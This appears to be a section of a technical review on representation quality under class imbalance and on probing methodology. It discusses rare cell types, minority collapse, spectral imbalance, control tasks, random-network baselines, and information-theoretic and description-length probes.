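| Focal | Extra weight on poorly predicted examples of any class | 0.662 | 0.605 |
| LDAM | A larger required margin for smaller classes | 0.693 | 0.644 |
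| Logit-adjusted | Log prevalence added to the logits during training | 0.650 | 0.632 |

Class-balanced loss and LDAM ranked best on macro-F1 across all the datasets. Logit adjustment raised recall on rare types but had the lowest precision on them. Much of its effect probably came from lowering the threshold for predicting those types.

Dong and Zhong also found that rare types with fewer training cells gained more from changing the loss. The correlation between the gain and the logarithm of the cell count was −0.77 across 19 types, and −0.53 when they included four more types that no loss recovered well. Each gain is the best of six test scores minus the score for cross-entropy, so it can't be negative, and noise alone would tend to make it larger for small classes.

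Two cell types in the multiple sclerosis data, oligodendrocyte C and phagocyte, had only three training cells each and scored badly with every loss. To find out whether the features contained any information about these types, Dong and Zhong fitted a class-balanced logistic regression to the features of models trained with cross-entropy. Its F1 was higher than the best result from the six losses for both types in all three models. For oligodendrocyte C in scGPT, it was 0.465 compared with 0.329. They conclude that the problem lies in training the classifier, and that the representation has not collapsed.

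However, the probe was trained on many more labelled cells of these classes than the output layer was. Dong and Zhong fitted it within the test set by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the cells and tests on the remaining fifth. Each fit therefore used about 27 of the 34 oligodendrocyte C cells and 66 of the 82 phagocytes, compared with three for the output layer. Any improvement could come entirely from the extra labels.

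The probe also had an easier task than the output layer because it was fitted and tested on cells from the same 12 patients, so it could use features that mark a cell type only in those patients. The output layer was trained on cells from nine other people and had to work on new patients.

Its predictions would also have been of limited use, because precision was low. If recall was 0.9, for example, an F1 of 0.465 means a precision of about 0.31, so about two in three of the cells it labelled oligodendrocyte C were something else. Geneformer's F1 on this type was 0.175, so at the same recall about nine in ten of its oligodendrocyte C labels would have been wrong.

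Even so, the result is far better than chance, since labelling cells at random can't give an F1 above 0.02 for a type that makes up 1% of cells. The features of the test cells therefore contained some linearly usable information about both types, at least within these patients. The experiment doesn't show that a better loss could have found this information from three cells.

Dong and Zhong also tried the probe on microglia, a type whose score depended heavily on the loss. The probe beat the best output layer by 4.3 points in scGPT but scored 8.5 points lower in scBERT and 1.6 lower in Geneformer. One would expect this pattern if the probe's advantage on the other two types came mostly from having more labels.

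Dong and Zhong attribute these failures to the geometry of the features. Phagocytes were close to two other cell types, which accounted for 91–97% of their misclassifications. This may reflect real biology, since phagocytes swallow debris from oligodendrocytes and so contain some oligodendrocyte RNA. In scGPT's features, 72.5% of the phagocytes' nearest neighbours from other types were oligodendrocyte A. But that measure leaves out neighbouring phagocytes, so it shows which other type is most similar but not whether the two are mixed together.

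The two explanations are compatible. Two cell types can be close overall and still differ consistently along one direction among hundreds. A probe trained on 66 phagocytes has some chance of finding that direction, but three phagocytes give a very poor estimate of it, whatever the loss.

### What a fair comparison needs

To learn why the output layer failed, one should change one thing at a time and test every classifier on the same new patients. For the two rare cell types, the comparison could look like this:

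| Classifier on the same frozen features | Rare cells used to fit it | What an improvement over the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original output layer | 3 | |
| Refit with the original class balance | The same 3 | The original fit was poor |
| Refit with reweighted classes or adjusted intercepts | The same 3 | The boundary favoured common types |
| Refit with added cells from other patients | 30, for example | There were too few labels |

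The additional cells could come from some of the 12 test patients, with the others kept for testing. Repeating the last refit with 3, 10 and 30 cells would show how quickly the score rises with the number of labels. Each fit needs to be repeated on several random draws of cells, because with so few, one unusual cell can move the boundary a long way.

Fine-tuning may also have moved the features of the three training cells away from where new cells of the same type appear. A probe refit on those three could then fail even though the new cells are easy to separate from other types. Refitting on cells the model never trained on avoids this problem.

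One should also compare all the classifiers at similar precision or by AUPRC, since a refit can seem to recover a rare type just by labelling more cells as rare. Giving the same additional labels to a classifier on raw gene activity would also help. Dong and Zhong's two classifiers of this kind scored zero on both rare types, but they too had only three cells of each.

### Why a success tells more than a failure

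A refit that works on new examples proves that a good linear rule exists, as long as those examples played no part in the search for it. This holds regardless of the search method, the number of labels used, or whether the original model could have found the rule. If the refit fails, that shows only that one procedure, with one set of labels, didn't find such a rule.

Another of Kang and colleagues' experiments shows that a probe can score badly on rare classes even when the features support a better score. They replaced the linear output layer with networks of two or three layers, trained on the same frozen features. On iNaturalist, recall for the rarest species fell from 66.1% with the linear layer to 60.6% with two layers and 60.1% with three. Yet the larger networks could have matched the linear layer exactly, because their hidden layers had 2,048 units, as many as there were features,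 and could have passed the features on unchanged. The lower scores must therefore come from how the networks trained or from overfitting.

A low score is stronger evidence against the representation when the probe is trained on more rare examples. If recall and precision stay low even with thousands of varied examples, a well-chosen penalty and an adjusted intercept, probably no linear rule on those features does much better. With three examples, the probe is likely to fail even when the features are good, as in the low-signal case of Lyu and colleagues' theory.

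## Can the representation itself be worse for some classes?

A representation can be worse for some classes even when every class has the same number of training images. Training a model on classes of unequal size may also give it worse features for the rare ones. This effect seems fairly small on average, especially if the model was trained without labels, but it can look large or small depending on which images the probe was trained on.

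To measure this damage, one has to change the model's own training data and keep the probe the same. Refitting a classifier on fixed features can't measure it.

### Balanced and long-tailed pretraining

In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) made pairs of equal-sized training sets from ImageNet, one balanced and one long-tailed. In each long-tailed set, the rarest class had 0.4% as many images as the most common one. The largest long-tailed set was ImageNet-LT, with about 116,000 images. On each set they trained one ResNet-50 with labels and another with MoCo v2, a contrastive method that doesn't use labels. They then fitted every linear probe on the full ImageNet training set, which has about 1,280 labelled images per class.

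Their measure is the relative gap, the share of accuracy lost by pretraining on the long-tailed set:

$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{long-tailed}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}} .$$

The table gives their probe accuracies and the gaps that follow from them.

| Pretraining images | MoCo v2, balanced | MoCo v2, long-tailed | Gap | Supervised, balanced | Supervised, long-tailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
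| 116,000 | 50.4 | 49.5 | 1.8% | 54.3 | 52.9 | 2.6% |
| 87,000 | 43.5 | 43.2 | 0.7% | 51.6 | 49.6 | 3.9% |
| 58,000 | 40.9 | 39.5 | 3.4% | 46.1 | 44.0 | 4.6% |
| 29,000 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 1.1% | 40.5 | 37.3 | 7.9% |
| 14,000 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 1.0% | 26.3 | 24.9 | 5.3% |

The supervised gap is larger at every size. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on birds, cars, aircraft and pets instead, the gap ranged from −0.5% to 0.3% for MoCo v2 and from 1.4% to 2.4% for supervised training. They don't report how much the ImageNet probe scores vary between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

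Even the supervised gaps are modest. Halving the balanced set from 116,000 to 58,000 images lowered the supervised network's score by 8.2 points, while making the larger set long-tailed lowered it by 1.4.

However, these are averages over all classes, and the loss on the rare ones could be much larger. A balanced set of 116,000 images has 116 per class, while the long-tailed set has up to 1,280 for its common classes. The features may have improved for those classes and become worse for the rare ones. Even if no class improved, an average loss of 0.9 points could come from a nine-point loss on the rarest tenth of classes and no change on the rest.

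### Why training without labels might help

Liu and colleagues suggest that supervised training only needs features that tell the common classes apart, whereas training without labels also picks up other ways in which common images vary. Some of those may happen to distinguish rare classes. They prove this for a simple model with two common classes and one rare class:

$$\text{common: } x = \pm e_1 - q\tau e_2 + \rho\xi, \qquad \text{rare: } x = e_2 + \rho\xi .$$

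Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions, $q$ is 0 or 1 at random, and $\rho\xi$ is noise. The sign of the $e_1$ term separates the two common classes. Both classes also vary along $e_2$, but this variation doesn't help tell them apart. A classifier needs $e_2$ only to recognize the rare class.

If the rare class has very few examples, the supervised network learns $e_1$ and then uses noise to fit the rare examples, so its features contain almost nothing of $e_2$. The label-free method recovers $e_2$ almost completely from the common examples. Its objective keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and $e_2$ is one of them because the theorem assumes that $\tau$ is large. If a rare cell type differed from the others only in a gene that no common type uses, the common examples would presumably not help the method learn that difference.

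A second test used altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Five common classes had 5,000 images each. In each image, the left half came from the labelled class and the right half from a random CIFAR-10 image. Five rare classes had 10 images each, with a blank left half and the labelled object on the right. Liu and colleagues trained one network with labels and one with SimCLR, then fitted probes on 25,000 labelled images of the rare classes. The probe scored 70.1% on SimCLR's features and 44.3% on the supervised ones. With features from a network trained on only the 50 rare images, it scored 36.5%, about the same as with random weights.

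This shows that the mechanism can work, but the experiment's design favors it. If the random right halves came evenly from all ten classes, about 12,500 of them showed objects from the "rare" classes. SimCLR could learn from all of these, while the supervised network's training objective did not reward using them. In a real dataset, images of common classes may contain much less that is relevant to a rare class.

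### Are rare classes as separable as common ones?

Testing whether a representation is worse for some classes requires measuring separability for each class, because an average can hide differences between them. *Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. It describes contrastive training as producing a balanced feature space, in which all classes are about equally linearly separable even if the training images were long-tailed.

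Later papers disagree about how general this is. *On Representation Learning Under Class Imbalance* calls self-supervised pretraining (training without labels) "insensitive to imbalance". *Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization* reports that the usual methods let common classes dominate the feature space while rare classes collapse.

Liu and colleagues' own experiments give some evidence of unequal treatment. They trained SimSiam, another label-free method, on a CIFAR-10 set with 5,000 images in each of five classes and 50 in each of the others. The gap between its loss on new images and its loss on training images was 0.035 for common classes and 0.081 for rare ones. With balanced data, the gaps for the same two groups were 0.038 and 0.037. So a network can overfit rare images even when it is trained without labels. The effect on the probe was small. Its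 accuracy was 84.3% with unequal classes and 85.8% with balanced ones. A penalty that acted more strongly on images in sparse parts of the feature space raised accuracy with unequal classes to 85.6%.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect weaker features. They study a small transformer whose inputs are mixtures of underlying features, some rarer than others. At the end of training, how strongly a neuron represents a feature is roughly proportional to that feature's frequency relative to the most frequent one. As the frequencies become more unequal, fewer neurons specialize in a single feature and more respond to mixtures.

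A linear probe can still use a weakly represented feature, but it needs large weights to do so, which an L2 penalty discourages. The usual rescaling of every dimension solves this only if one dimension represents little besides the rare feature. The theory also concerns rare features, whereas a rare class may differ from the others in a combination of common features.

### Minority collapse

Supervised training can fail more drastically. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) simplifies a network by treating each training example's features as numbers that the optimizer can choose freely, subject only to limits on the average squared length of the feature vectors and of the output layer's weight vectors. With $K$ balanced classes, the best solution puts all the examples of a class at a single point and spreads the classes as far apart as possible,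 with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between the feature vectors of any two classes. Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its features.

When classes differ in size, let $R$ be the number of examples in each common class divided by the number in each rare one. As $R$ grows, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together, and above some threshold they become identical. For any given input, the output layer then gives all the rare classes equal probability. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

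On an example from a common class, the logits of the rare classes only have to be low. Replacing the rare weight vectors with their average never increases the loss on such an example, because the exponential function in the softmax is convex. Averaging also reduces their mean length, which leaves more of the allowed length for separating common classes. Keeping the rare vectors apart lowers the loss only on rare examples, which contribute a small part of the total loss.

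A rough calculation explains why the collapse can be complete at a finite $R$. Suppose the rare classes differ by about $a$ in their weight vectors and by about $b$ in their features. Telling them apart requires both differences, so the gain is about $s\,ab$, where $s$ is proportional to the rare classes' share of the data. The cost in length is about

$$c_1 a^2 + c_2 b^2 \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{c_1 c_2}\;ab .$$

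If $s$ is below $2\sqrt{c_1c_2}$, even a tiny separation increases the L2 penalty more than it reduces the classification loss. Strengthening the penalty raises $c_1$ and $c_2$, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that collapse then occurs at a lower $R$. They proved collapse only in the limit as $R$ goes to infinity and found the finite threshold numerically.

They also observed the collapse in real networks, though sometimes only at extreme ratios. In a ResNet-18 trained on seven common and three rare CIFAR-10 classes, the rare classes' weight vectors became parallel at $R = 5{,}000$, when each rare class had one image. By comparison, the largest class in ImageNet-LT has 256 times as many images as the smallest.

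In the simplified model, the features of the rare classes merge too. Once the classes share a weight vector, the optimization problem is the same for all their examples, so the best features are also the same. That model treats features as free variables, but a real network computes them from the image, using layers that learned mostly from common classes, and two images that look different will usually still get different features. Under minority collapse, training no longer pushes the rare classes apart, but it doesn't remove the differences already in their features. An output layer can therefore be useless for these classes while a new probe on the same features does much better, as in the retraining experiments on ImageNet-LT.

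Low accuracy on rare classes is also weak evidence of collapse, since many of the errors in these networks were rare images labelled as common classes, and low prevalence alone can cause such errors. Fang and colleagues trained networks on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 6,000 images per common class and six per rare class. Repeating the rare images raised accuracy on those classes from 15.3% to 41.1% in one network but only from 5.5% to 8.1% in another. These figures are for whichever of four repetition rates gave the best test accuracy, which was never 1,000, the rate that made the classes equal in size. In the simplified model, that rate restores equal angles between all the weight vectors, but copies of six images add no new information about a class.

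### Class gaps on balanced data

Features can be worse for some classes than for others even when all classes are the same size. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (Kaushik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of this difference to how widely each class's examples are scattered. The eigenvalues of a class's feature covariance matrix measure this scatter along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and spectral imbalance means that they differ between classes.

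Suppose two classes are normally distributed with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_{-1}$. A linear classifier with weights $\beta$ and no intercept misclassifies a share of class $y$ equal to

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\beta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma_y\,\beta}}\right).$$

The numerator is how far the class's mean lies on the correct side of the boundary, which is the same for both classes. The denominator is the class's standard deviation in the direction the classifier uses. If both means are 2 units from the boundary and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the error is 2.3% for the compact class and 15.9% for the scattered one. Moving the boundary towards the compact class can make both errors 9.1%, but the average stays almost the same.

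A wide spread also makes the direction $\beta$ harder to learn. Kaushik and colleagues gave two classes equal numbers of examples and scaled up one class's eigenvalues. In both theory and simulation, that class's error rose steeply and the other class's error rose somewhat.

They then examined 11 pretrained image encoders on ImageNet, including ResNets and vision transformers. Classes with larger eigenvalues tended to have lower accuracy. For the most predictive eigenvalue in each encoder, the correlation averaged −0.69. They also fitted a curve $\lambda_i = a\,i^{-b}$ to each class's eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. The scale $a$ had an average correlation of −0.68 with accuracy, but the rate of decay $b$ was not strongly related to it. The correlation of −0.69 accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy between classes. Part of that correlation may also arise because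 the eigenvalues and accuracies were measured on the same validation images, and a few unusual images can both widen a class and cause errors.

To compare whole encoders, Kaushik and colleagues sorted the classes by a spectral measure such as $a$ and divided the 100th value by the first. Across 11 encoders, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy gap between the best and worst 100 classes, divided by average accuracy. Computing the score requires no classifier. But with so few encoders, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.65 to 0.97, and the score leaves out the other 900 classes.

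Weak classes differ between encoders. On average, 31% of classes differed by more than 100 places in the accuracy ranking between two encoders. Some of this is noise, because with 50 test images per class, a few images can move a class that far. Still, which classes are weak seems to depend on more than how hard their images are. Kaushik and colleagues describe spectral imbalance as one of possibly several factors and leave open how training produces it.

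### How much depends on the probe's own training data?

*Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (Lin and Yuan, 2025) seems to contradict the encouraging results for training without labels. Lin and Yuan fitted linear probes to networks trained on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. They compared SimCLR with their own contrastive method, balanced negative sampling (BNS), which uses labels to decide which images should have similar features.

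| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 55.1 | 50.2 | 10.1 | 39.9 |
| CIFAR-100, BNS | 57.2 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 66.7 | 63.5 | 34.8 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-10, BNS | 69.4 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

On CIFAR-100, where each rare class has fewer than 20 training images, the gap between common and rare classes is 45 points for SimCLR and 31 for BNS. On CIFAR-10, the gap is 52.7 points for KCL, which *Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces* introduced to produce balanced features.

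Lin and Yuan do not say whether they trained the probes on balanced images. If they used the long-tailed sets, each rare CIFAR-100 class had 5 to 19 labels, and low prevalence and overfitting on the rare classes could produce a large gap even with good features. If they used the full balanced sets, with 500 images per class, the same gap would be strong evidence that the features were bad.

Liu and colleagues' results point towards the first explanation. They trained SimSiam on a CIFAR-10 set with the same 100:1 ratio, also using a ResNet-18. A probe fitted on all 50,000 balanced images reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 82.0% after pretraining on a balanced set the same size as the imbalanced one. Lin and Yuan's SimCLR network scored 56.5%. But its accuracy was only 66.7% even on common classes, so the probe's class balance can't explain the whole difference, and their encoder was probably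 weaker too.

The comparison between SimCLR and BNS is more informative. On CIFAR-10, BNS raised accuracy by 33 points on rare classes and by three on common ones. If both used the same probe recipe, the change in features must have caused these gains. SimCLR's features may still have contained the necessary information, and BNS may have put it in a form that a probe can learn from fewer labels. A smaller gap between common and rare classes also isn't always a sign of better features. With one setting of BNS, rare classes scored 73.0% and common ones 65.1%, but overall accuracy was slightly lower than with the setting in the table.

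The studies therefore conflict less than you would think from their headline numbers. With over a thousand labels per class, Liu and colleagues mostly measured whether the features contained usable information about the classes. The accuracy of a probe trained on ten labels also depends on how easily it can find that information, and this matters more to someone with only ten labelled examples.

To separate the two effects, one could pretrain one network on a balanced set and another on a long-tailed set of equal size, then fit both a balanced and a long-tailed probe to each network. The best comparison is between a class's recall when it was rare in pretraining and its recall when it was not. Comparing rare classes with common ones would also include the differences that Kaushik and colleagues found in balanced data.

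## Could an untrained representation or a flexible probe score as well?

An untrained representation or a flexible probe can often score as well if the score is accuracy. A probe with a hidden layer can get over 90% of labels right even when researchers chose those labels at random, and a linear probe can be nearly perfect on features from a network with random weights. This matters little for ranking models, where every model gets the same probe, but it matters a lot for the claim that a model has learned a property.

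### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word in a sentence. The features came from ELMo, an early language model with a layer of word embeddings and two layers that use the rest of the sentence as context.

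A control task keeps the same features and the same set of tags but makes the labels meaningless. Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" draws the tag for prepositions, it is a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting this, so the probe has to identify each word from its features and memorize the word's tag. For words that never appeared in training, it can only guess. They then define

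$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

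The hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, probably in part because accuracy counts every occurrence of a word, so memorizing the tags of the most frequent words gets many occurrences right. Shrinking the probe lowered accuracy on the random tags but barely changed it on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't consistently help.

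A probe with low selectivity can still be the right choice. In the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7 but scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the simplest probe. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the simplest probe couldn't extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo.

A control task can prevent researchers from misreading a high probe score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether nonlinear probes could read the colour of an object from six language models. On one Llama model, the correct colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82.4% of the time, but the probe scored 88.2% on the control task. Control scores matched or beat the real scores on all six models. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning which words were colours.

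Control tasks don't suit every experiment. Belinkov says it is less clear how to build one for properties of whole sentences, where there is no repeated word to memorize. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses different words for training and testing, so a probe can't score well just by memorizing words.

Random labels are also informative only if the test set repeats a pattern that the probe could have memorized. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict which answer the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to a multiple-choice question. An attentive probe scored 88.0%, a linear probe 31.9%, and an attentive probe trained on random labels 28.2%, close to chance. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that the attentive probe reads out information without doing extra computation of its own. But if each question gets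 its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new questions better than chance, however much computation it does, so the control seems to rule out very little.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the same control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values.

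| Accuracy (%) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Trained GPT-2, nonlinear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Untrained GPT-2, linear probe | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| Untrained GPT-2, nonlinear probe | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |

The control score depends on the network as well as the probe. It was lower on random features than on trained ones, by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the nonlinear one. A probe must tell words apart to solve the control task, and the trained features evidently make this easier. Li and colleagues trained every probe for a single pass through the data, so slow learning on the random features may explain part of the drop.

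In Hewitt and Liang's results, the control score also changes with the features, sometimes in the other direction. They kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced the layers above them with an untrained network. A linear probe on that network got 75.7% of the random tags right, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 65.2% on its second. Words were easiest to identify in the untrained layers, presumably because training had blended each word with its context.

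Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to choose between probes on the same features, but a high value doesn't by itself show that training created those features. The untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6, and their accuracy of 96.3% on the real tags was less than a point below that of ELMo's best layer. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify a word can usually predict its tag.

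Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is a direct way to find out what training contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from BERT with random weights. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so their output still differs between a review that contains "awful" and one that contains "superb". The paper recommends treating random networks as a null hypothesis, and reports that this removes some apparent discoveries from probing and makes others much smaller.

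Which weights to randomize depends on what the baseline is meant to test. Randomizing all of them tests the effect of all the training, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest tests only what the later layers learned. Untrained baselines can also be fairly weak. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches language models for individual dimensions that mark a concept. Its scores, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, were 0.60 to 0.68 for three untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions.

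### The argument from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that one should restrain the probe at all. They start from the assumption that probing should measure the mutual information between features $Z$ and a label $Y$,

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the features and can use them perfectly. A real probe $q$ gives an estimate of the second term, because its average loss on new examples is

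$$H_q(Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, $p$. It is never negative, so the loss is never below $H(Y \mid Z)$, and $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z)$ is never more than the true information. For example, English part-of-speech tags had an uncertainty of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the features contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A better probe brings this estimate closer to the true value, so on this view one should always use the most accurate probe, however complex.

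The next step makes the whole exercise look pointless. As Alain and Bengio had noted for images, processing an input can't add information about its label. Pimentel and colleagues add that BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences exactly the same features. In principle one could then recover the sentence from the features, so nothing is lost either, and

$$I(Y;\text{BERT}(X)) = I(Y;X).$$

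BERT's features contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. The proof of this doesn't depend on training, so the same is true of an untrained BERT, as long as it gives different sentences different features.

Their experiments showed that real probes fall far short of this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Since BERT's features identify the word, they must contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, probes on BERT did no better at predicting parts of speech. In Basque they did worse, with a loss of 0.36 bits compared with 0.29 for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, although they had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They conclude that researchers need a rigorous definition of how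 easy information is to extract, but don't offer one.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the representation and the probe. They rewrite the probe's loss as

$$H_q(Y \mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

and point out that it can be low either because the features are informative or because the probe fits well. This is true, but the loss can't fall below $H(Y) - I(Y;Z)$, so a low loss on new examples always requires informative features. A small KL term means only that the probe has found most of what is there. Pimentel and colleagues are right about this, given what they chose to measure.

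Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity is nearly equivalent to a measure that randomizes the features and keeps the labels, which Pimentel and colleagues had proposed in its place. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the features. In Hewitt and Liang's design they aren't, because the word determines the label and can be inferred from the features. The experiments also give the claim only weak support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language.

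### Information that a linear probe can use

A better reply is to change what one measures. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original text, but someone without the key can't use it. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors:

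$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid Z)\big].$$

The second formula is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for predictors that ignore the features. The difference between them is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, and the information that an ideal linear probe could use if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers with a softmax.

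Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose an input has two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label depends on whether they match. The input contains one bit of information about the label, but the best linear probe on the two numbers gives both labels equal probability, so the usable information is zero. If a layer multiplies the numbers together, a linear probe on the product can predict the label perfectly, and the usable information is one bit. Alain and Bengio's probes were measuring this kind of increase when their error fell with depth.

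Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Conditional probing* to answer the proof by Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the proof but conclude that mutual information is not the right goal for probing. A code that gives each sentence its own arbitrary whole number has the same mutual information with grammar as BERT does, yet BERT is obviously more useful.

They also found a way to measure what a layer adds to a simple baseline. They gave one probe the word embeddings together with the layer's features, gave another the embeddings alone, and took the difference in their losses. ELMo's first layer had beaten its second on part-of-speech tagging, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that this was partly because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Subtracting the score of a probe on the embeddings from the score of a probe on each layer alone gave 0.20 bits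 for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. With the embeddings included in both probes, the layers scored 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the first layer's lead.

The result always depends on the predictor family $\mathcal{V}$, and the theory provides no rule for choosing it. Linear predictors are the natural choice for someone who plans to train a linear classifier on the features, but the choice is less clear when the goal is to learn what the model "encodes", since its later layers are nonlinear.

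The definition also uses the best rule in the family, but a rare class often has too few labels to find it.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use a score that includes how hard it is to find the rule linking features to labels. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the features of $n$ examples, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits needed to send all the labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.15 bits when $p = 0.9$. The score also includes the extra bits needed because the receiver doesn't have the trained probe.

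The online code does this without sending any weights. The two agree in advance on the type of probe, the training method and the random seed, and divide the examples into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block with no probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the second. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the third block, and continue to the end. The total is

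$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid z_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights learned from the first $t_i$ examples.

This invented example has 800 labels from four classes and two sets of features, A and B. Each entry is the number of labels in a block multiplied by the average number of bits needed to encode one label.

| Labels sent | Probe's training examples | Features A | Features B |
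|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 100 × 2.0 = 200 | 100 × 2.0 = 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 100 × 1.6 = 160 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 | 200 × 1.2 = 240 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 |
| Total | | 540 bits | 760 bits |

By the last block the two probes are equally good, so an ordinary test at that point would show no difference. The code for A is shorter because a probe can learn the rule from fewer labels with A. Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 1,600 bits.

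Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. They report code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real tags: accuracy | Real tags: code | Random tags: accuracy | Random tags: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

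On the word embeddings, probes are more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags need a much longer code. A probe needs many examples to memorize thousands of arbitrary pairs, but relatively few to learn the regularities of grammar. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings on this layer, while ranking them by code length gave the wrong order in none.

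A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take few bits, and training removes units that would add more bits than they save. On the first contextual layer, training cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar totals, even though one counts bits for labels and the other for weights.

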